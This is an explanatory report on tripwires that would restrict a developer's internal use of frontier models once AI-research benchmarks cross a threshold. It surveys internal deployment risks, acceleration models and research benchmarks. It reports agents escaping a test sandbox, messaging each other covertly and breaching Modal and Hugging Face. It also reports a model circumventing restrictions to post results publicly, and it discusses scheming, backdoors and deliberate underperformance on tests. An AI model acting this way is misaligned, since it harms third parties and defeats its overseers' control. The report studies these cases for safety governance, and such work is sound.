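# Public Benchmarks of AI Research Ability as a Trigger for Restricting Internal Use of Frontier Models

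## Internal use of frontier models and the idea of a tripwire

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use them internally first. Internal use, which many authors call internal deployment, means use by the developer's own staff and systems of a model that has not been released to the public and may never be. This use includes AI research and development (AI R&D), the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, so an unreleased model often helps to build the next one.

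Under one proposed safeguard, companies or outside testers would frequently measure how well each new model does AI R&D and publish the results, and a company would not use a model internally if it reached a set level. Whether this could work depends first on how a model moves through a company before release and what can go wrong during that process.

### From training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, 2026, describes what happens next, and a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves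 from one stage to the next. During research, staff train, test and use the model in an isolated environment. They then take it out of isolation and use it for their ordinary work, for example through a version of ChatGPT for employees, and the behaviour they observe informs the decision on release. At this point the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a large change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

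Agents do much of the work. These are models that run in a loop with tools, editing files, starting programs and checking the results, often without a person approving each step. The runs can be far larger than anything a customer would set up. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. Code is the most visible product of internal use. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

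The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each stayed inside their companies for months before release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). Delaney and Acharya see benefits in the delay, since companies use it for safety testing and could also use it to let cyber defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. But companies also have a commercial motive to keep models internal. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers speeds up its owner's research, and selling access gives competitors the same help. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this motive to grow until companies kept some of their best systems internal permanently.

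### What a check before public release misses

In OpenAI's scheme, outside tests and the system card, a public summary of a model's abilities and safety results, come only with public release. The company itself conducts the review before internal use. Even this kind of review is fairly recent. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal use appeared to be absent across the industry. If a company saves its serious checks for the release date, its staff use the model without them in the preceding months.

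Theft is the clearest example of a risk that a check at release comes too late to prevent, because a thief who wants to match the leading company, rather than trail it by some months, has to take the internal model. Delaney and Acharya cite a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, which ranges from deterring hobbyists to withstanding the world's most elite attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two. They also note that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some of OpenAI's staff were raising concerns about its security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. An intruder could also tamper with a model that helps train its successors, which could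 plant a flaw in all of them. Delaney and Acharya point to a 2024 experiment in which researchers built models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only under a particular trigger.

Insiders pose a different problem because they don't need to break in. Stix and colleagues describe the "privileged access" of people inside a company, who can use a system that nobody else has, perhaps with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version will have. In their hypothetical scenario, a small group uses such a system for AI research, gains economic and political power unobserved, and becomes able to disrupt democratic institutions. OpenAI does apply the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to its internal and public models. These filters can catch an employee who asks for help with a weapon, but they don't address company leaders' use of the model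 for AI research.

The model itself may also act harmfully. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They note that work on AI R&D would give such a system resources and influence over later models. More ordinary failures also matter, such as a model pursuing an assigned task by unauthorised means.

If models take over a growing part of AI research, a company may also move well ahead of what governments and the public believe to be the state of the art, especially if better models in turn speed up the research. Outsiders who examine a model at release can learn what it can do, but not how quickly the company developed it or how much of the work AI did. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, stated in 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." California and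 the European Union have since begun to set legal requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release caused harm outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21 and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the ability to attack software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find the upper limit of their ability, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Agents working on the hardest tasks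 got around the isolation, set up an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They then entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this raised their scores, and most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's version of the test required.

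Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several such signs. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had also warned top executives months earlier, and that the executives told them testing had to go ahead as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

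A research prototype for internal use drove most of the activity, and checks tied to public release would not have covered it, so the incident is good evidence that safeguards are needed before release. It is weaker evidence for withholding internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. It was running without its usual protections, and OpenAI later found that the normal ChatGPT software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The harm also came from a test rather than from staff using the model in their work, so a rule that took the prototype away from staff but let testing continue would not have prevented it. Because a safeguard based on measurement requires testing, the tests themselves need containment and monitoring. OpenAI estimated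 that the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing exactly what to look for.

In its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained why it had paused some of its training. It concluded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

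### If-then commitments and tripwires

If the risk grows with capability, one response is to decide beforehand what a company must do at each level of capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the version of this idea that later debate took up. An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that the company will delay using or even developing the model until they are. The capability that triggers these requirements is the tripwire. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have made sure that customers cannot easily get such guidance from it.

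The attraction is that nobody has to agree today on how dangerous AI is. A company that thinks a capability decades away gives up little by promising to respond to it, and the costly measures wait until there is a reason for them. Karnofsky traces the first major discussion to late 2023, when AI companies began to publish safety policies built this way. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly detailed ones, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar. None of the policies explained how its authors had chosen the tripwires. Karnofsky therefore proposed criteria:

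- The capability connects to a plausible threat.
- The protections are hard to build; if they are cheap, a company should simply adopt them now.
- The possible damage is very large, which he put at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

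A threshold is the level at which a tripwire is set, in words or as a number. The companies' early policies set theirs imprecisely, with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky proposed using a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could run in practice. In the weapon example, a model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but since no harder test would be available, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability. Developers can also use easier tests of something that the limit eval requires. Failing one is evidence that a model is still below the tripwire, but passing one tells the developer little. As models improve, they will start to pass these easier tests, which will then no longer provide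 reassurance, even though the results won't prove that the models are dangerous.

### Five links

Karnofsky left aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, but a tripwire needs all three to restrict anything. Suppose a company runs the same research tasks on its newest model every month. It has announced a limit of 70%, and this month's score is 74%. Someone with the authority to do so must now accept the result and declare that the commitment applies. Staff and agents then lose access to the model, perhaps with exceptions for safety work. They regain it once the company has met a condition it stated in advance, such as adding safeguards that outside testers have tried and failed to defeat. The mechanism thus needs a measurement, a threshold, a decision, a restriction and a condition for lifting the restriction, and all of them must work. A good benchmark achieves nothing if executives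 can ignore the result, and a company has a strong reason not to trigger a restriction that it has no way to lift. Company policies already contain some of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, oversight of whether companies follow their policies, and elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test.

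OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small real case that shows most of the chain. OpenAI had given staff limited access to an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. The model did things that the tests before internal use had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions rather than single actions, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

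So a company can withdraw a model from its own staff and restore access based on a test. However, the pause began because people saw the model misbehave in use, not because a score crossed a preset threshold. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is a difficulty for a tripwire, because the company found the problem through limited internal use, and a full ban would have removed that source of knowledge along with the risk.

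### Why measure AI research ability

Karnofsky listed six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, and one concerns persuasion at scale. The last, the ability to automate AI R&D or speed it up dramatically, is particularly relevant to internal use. The other five become most dangerous when many people can use the model, and Karnofsky's first criterion asks what would happen if a developer deployed the model widely. AI research ability takes effect even without customers, because the developer already has the computers, code and researchers. It also bears on the other five tripwires, because faster AI research brings every other capability closer. And the better a model is at research, the more its owner gains by keeping it hidden.

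A public benchmark of AI research ability is an uneven gauge of the risks of internal use. It is directly relevant to unseen acceleration, and it has some bearing on theft, because a model that can do AI research is more worth stealing. It is only an indirect sign of whether a model will take harmful actions. OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident attribute the break-in to skill at attacking software and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, not to research ability. Research ability and harmful actions may still be linked. One of the failures that led OpenAI to withdraw its long-running model from staff happened on an AI R&D task, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the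 result on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

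## What a test of AI research ability has to predict

A score on AI research tasks is useful for a tripwire only if it predicts how much faster AI will progress once a company puts the model to work, and how well people will still be able to oversee the research. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants shared concerns about both effects. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of that research and have less time to respond to what it produces.

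An acceleration factor is how many times faster AI progress is than in a stated comparison, either an earlier period or the same period without AI help. If a company has doubled its pace since last year partly by buying more computers, its factor is 2 compared with last year but lower compared with this year without AI help. Progress also needs a unit, such as effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better software. A METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), used effective compute to define a threefold acceleration for forecasters, but still found signs that some of them had understood the term differently.

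In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI help can narrow this gap, because it frees researchers' time for checking and because agents leave extensive logs. It can also widen the gap, because agents produce code and experiments faster than people can review them, and researchers who no longer handle the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues' fourteen measures include scores on research tasks, which they treat as evidence about automation and the pace of progress, but not about oversight. To measure oversight, a company needs other figures, such as the share of AI-written code and analyses that turn out to be defective.

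### From capability to faster progress

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. A weaker form can operate while people still do much of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. He measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

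Davidson reassessed each link in November 2026, after METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the ECI led to a large rise in how much research work models could do.

The link from labour to total effort is less certain because research also needs compute. A team that thinks ten times faster still has to wait for its experiments to finish. If compute were a strong bottleneck, extra labour should have achieved little, since compute growth had not sped up. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this out, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. The benefits of some new methods may also appear only in larger training runs, which labour alone can't provide.

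He now thinks the link from effort to capability is a little stronger than he had thought, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link instead, since something made progress faster.

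Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to combine such links. Each has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Let *a* be the effect of better algorithms on capability, *b* the effect of capability on the rate at which new improvements arrive, and *d* the direct effect of past improvements on that rate. Progress then accelerates by itself, with no additional people or compute, if

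*d* + *a* × *b* > 1.

With invented values of 0.2 for *d*, 0.8 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, the sum is 0.92 and growth gradually slows. If *b* rises to 1.1, the sum is 1.08 and growth speeds up. A benchmark measures the level of capability, not any of these three numbers, so the same score could precede either outcome.

Labour also has to accelerate much more than the progress it produces. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Progress also comes from growth in training compute, so software would have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding those improvements, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The requirement then grows because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and Cotra's rough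 estimate for a company that has already spent several months at the faster pace is tenfold. A threshold of "ten times" for labour could therefore describe the same situation as a threshold of "twice" for progress.

### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a model does 80 hours' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 28 hours. The work goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

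1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does half the work in no time at all, the whole goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as ever.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole if AI does its share 10 times faster | Speed-up of the whole if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
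| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When AI is very fast, the overall speed-up depends almost entirely on the last few per cent of the work, which AI doesn't speed up. A benchmark that leaves out this work can't distinguish a twentyfold speed-up from a hundredfold one. The time people spend checking the model's output is also part of the slow share, so pressure to move fast is also pressure to reduce oversight. If 10 of the 20 remaining hours in the example are review and the company skips it, the project takes 18 hours and is 5.6 times faster than without AI.

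The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a real company would change the mix. Once coding and small experiments take almost no time or money, researchers can try twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Tadepalli (2026) models this reallocation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If automated tasks can't replace the remaining ones at all, the model has the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. With the degree of replacement Tadepalli uses, automating half of the tasks could raise research output almost sixfold instead of twofold if AI labour were unlimited.

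Computing power limits how much AI can raise a company's research output, because agents need computers to run on. Suppose a company's computers can supply three times as much research labour as its staff. In Tadepalli's model, its output can then reach at most four times the original level, and it gets there once AI can do 75% of the tasks. Extending AI to the remaining tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly. Experiments need compute too, and it is an open question how far labour can make up for a shortage of it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated that labour replaces compute easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all once they allowed for the growing size of experiments on frontier models.

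Even under the strict formula, progress can double well before AI does all the work. Cotra's starting figure of 4 to 9 times as much labour corresponds to AI taking over between 75% and 89% of the work, if AI's share takes no time. A tripwire set at full automation would therefore trip too late. METR (2026) raised this objection in a May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the argument covered, but found that the argument did not account for substantial acceleration short of full automation.

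### Whether acceleration would feed on itself

An intelligence explosion is a runaway version of the loop, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next until AI far exceeds human ability. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, thought in the 1960s that one would certainly follow once a machine could design better machines. Cotra expects researchers to become faster still as models improve. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) within a year.

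The main objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each round of improvement has to yield enough extra research to complete the next, harder round. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires a one-point rise in the ECI to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. It requires fast growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the research output AI gets from each unit of compute. Each must more than double when cumulative research effort doubles. The estimated number of doublings per doubling of effort is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for output per unit of compute, but both 95% ranges extend well below one. Because those ranges are so wide, the 49% figure reflects ignorance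 about the inputs more than it forecasts an outcome. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which would lower the figure.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. This argument mostly concerns the world outside the company, since slow change in hospitals and regulators would do little to stop a company's internal research from accelerating. They also argue that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily verified answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. If this weakness lasts, open-ended work becomes the slow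 share in Amdahl's law and limits how much AI can speed up the company's research.

The reported doubling at Anthropic is some evidence against them, since it happened while models still had this weakness. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. That evidence may partly have measured progress that doesn't extend to tasks without clear answers.

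More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that each side had a ready explanation for contrary evidence. Those who expect fast progress blame a model's failures on poor software tools that someone will soon fix, while those who expect a plateau say that each newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and check. Another disagreement is whether skill at AI research carries over to fields such as biology or manufacturing, where models may need new data and slow physical experiments.

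A tripwire can be useful even if we don't know whether automated research would lead to an explosion. Davidson considers an explosion far from inevitable, but he still expects automated research to make progress 2 to 3 times faster and doubts that society could cope even with that. Whether an explosion would happen matters more for timing. If acceleration compounds, a company has less time between the first clear warning and a pace that nobody can oversee, so the threshold has to be lower and the tests more frequent.

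### The parts of AI research

How much open-ended work limits the loop depends on what AI research consists of. Drawing on the divisions that Toner and colleagues and Chan and colleagues use, one can separate five activities:

| Activity | Example | How a test could score it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Making a training program run faster | Run the program and time it |
| Running experiments | Monitoring a training run and restarting it after a fault | Largely automatic, but realistic runs need a lot of compute |
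| Analysing results | Finding out why a change made a model worse | Compare with the true cause if someone knows it; otherwise ask experts |
| Judging ideas | Predicting which of two methods will work better | Compare with the results of finished experiments |
| Choosing directions | Deciding what a team should work on for six months | No answer key; the outcome takes months, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have achieved |

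Judging ideas is easier to score than it sounds. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But such a test covers only ideas that somebody has already tried, and the published ones may be in the model's training data. Choosing research directions is the hardest activity to score, because a good choice depends on the company's other projects and on how much compute the company can spare.

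Toner and colleagues arrange the possible benchmarks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments and none for the top two rungs. Since evidence from the top rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation, they suggest watching how quickly models climb the lower ones. METR has since run an open-ended test in which models designed new AI evaluations and its own staff graded them. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

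One reason to expect benchmarks to overstate models' research ability is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks for those tasks are also the easiest to build. Companies can therefore train models most effectively on the kinds of task that testers use, and high scores on them may be weak evidence of how well models do the rest of a researcher's job.

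### Requirements for a tripwire benchmark

These arguments lead to six requirements for a benchmark whose scores could cost a company the use of its best model.

- The tasks cover all five activities, including those that need expert graders. Otherwise a score can approach 100% while the untested work still holds research back.
- Models work with realistic amounts of compute and time. Chan and colleagues note that real research has ambiguous aims, long durations and messy feedback, which short tasks lack. Testers should also record the compute behind each success. In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth of research output per unit of compute is the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion, and a simple pass rate gives no information about it.
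- There is room above current scores. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which models score so high that it no longer separates them. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, asked in an early 2025 call for benchmark proposals for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Difficulty alone doesn't last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score had by then gone from under 2% at release to 25%. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that research-related capabilities were becoming harder to measure.
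- Nobody can easily fake a score in either direction. Companies usually want high scores, and secret tasks help to stop them from training on the answers. A tripwire gives them a reason to want low ones. Open Philanthropy's call asks how easily a developer could adjust a model to do worse on a particular test without anyone noticing.
- Scores are comparable across companies. Results can change with the tools and instructions a model gets, so testers need a common standard of elicitation. Without one, a company could stay below the threshold by making less effort to get good results.
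- Someone has tested the link between scores and real acceleration. Open Philanthropy calls the general property construct validity: high scores should go with high performance in real work, and low scores with poor performance.

Some of these requirements conflict. Toner and colleagues write that the most realistic test environments would be copies of real ones, with their code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material private, so it can't be used in a test common to all of them. Public material could be used instead, but it may already be in the models' training data.

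To test whether scores predict acceleration, researchers would need to record the scores of successive models and measure how the pace of research changed after staff began using each one. They would have to separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and computers, with only a few major models a year from each company to compare. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish to help: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have little of this information so far. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

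## Benchmarks built from research tasks

Most existing tests of AI research ability were designed to compare models with skilled people on tasks that a computer could mark. None was designed as a trigger for restricting models. Since 2024 the tasks have become longer and less tidy, and a few recent studies have given models whole research questions to answer. Results depend heavily on the kind of task. In 2026 models have matched or beaten skilled people at speeding up code, but have failed to write a research paper that an expert would accept.

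### Early designs

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, consists of seven problems in machine-learning engineering. For each problem, the model gets working code, access to the graphics processors used to train AI, and usually a way to score its attempts, and it must submit a version that scores better. In one problem, which METR's David Rein explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers with which it represents words) have been scrambled, and the model has to find out how and repair them. Since each problem has its own unit, such as seconds or prediction error, METR converts the results to a common scale on which the starting code scores 0, a strong expert solution scores 1, and a better solution scores above 1.

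For RE-Bench, METR had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each, with web access and AI chatbots allowed. The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. The agents started fast but gained little from extra time. Newer models do much better. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) mentioned high RE-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and thought them legitimate.

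MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The model gets a competition's description and data and has a day to submit predictions for examples whose answers it can't see. A program compares its result with the human leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the score is high enough. The best system at release won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By January 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had won medals in 56%, according to its developers, and models have improved a good deal since. Kaggle competitions have a fixed target and prepared data, so MLE-bench tests ordinary machine learning skill more than the ability to do frontier research.

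CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers published in 2024, tests whether a model can reproduce a published study. Given the study's code and data, the model must install the right software, run the code, and answer questions about the output. A program checks the answers against the known results. At release the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the creators, declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%. The same model had first scored 42% with the creators' own agent software, which understated its ability partly because of weak elicitation. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting mistakes in the marking raised it to 95%.

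PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is harder because the model doesn't get the original code. The model reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code that repeats the experiments. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and another AI model judges whether a submission meets each one. The best agent scored 21% at launch, while PhD students reached 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours. Later that year, DeepCode's developers reported that their system beat the students on a lighter version that grades the code without running it.

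In all four cases a good answer existed before the model started. Later benchmarks are closer to what AI companies do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, a model has a fixed time to train small language models to answer questions better. In MLS-Bench, it must improve a known algorithm, and a program compares the improvement with those of human experts. Agents have also exceeded a human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software. *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) describes that score as effectively the ceiling.

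### Measuring tasks in human time

A 60% score on MLE-bench is not comparable to a 60% score on CORE-Bench, and neither helps to compare models released years apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

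METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, although a hard mathematics problem can be short. In the AXRP interview, Rein says that METR deliberately tried to leave expertise out of this measure. Models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but they failed at errands with many steps. Task length roughly tracks the number of actions a person has to take in sequence, though Rein concedes that this idea is hard to define precisely.

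Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from a set called HCAST, which includes finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). RE-Bench supplied seven more, each eight hours long. Skilled contractors made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times to keep one slow worker from dominating the result. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long rather than five.

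The model then attempts the same tasks. In the process that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it makes six independent runs at each one, inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their output. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

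where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *b* the steepness of the curve and *H* the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the fraction is one half.

Suppose a suite has five tasks at each of five lengths, so that a model makes 30 runs per length. These numbers are invented:

| Human time for the task | Successful runs out of 30 | Success rate | Success rate of a later model with twice the horizon |
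|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 80% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 20 | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 15 | 50% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 20% | 33% |

The curve with *H* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 fits the first model exactly, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in practice, with 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons for real models because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. The last column shows that the later model's doubled horizon raises its success rate on a four-hour task only from one in two to two in three.

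The figure measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

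An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

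### METR's update of November 2026

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models that Kwa and colleagues tested, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers extended that trend and estimated that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't support estimates above 16 hours. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new, harder set. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than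 threefold when the doubling time is seven months. If the 3.6-month pace held, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month within ten months, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. This comparison is rough because the task set changed.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people. The models usually match or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks. This comparison is more informative than a pass rate for tasks like those in RE-Bench, where a solution can always be a little faster or more accurate, so there is no natural threshold for calling it correct.

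Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test in which METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful is especially relevant to a tripwire, since inventing a good experiment is part of AI research. But a count of useful designs is a coarse measure. It stays at zero while designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, so it gives no warning until a model produces a useful one. The graders also judged usefulness by the needs of one organisation. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the zero doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

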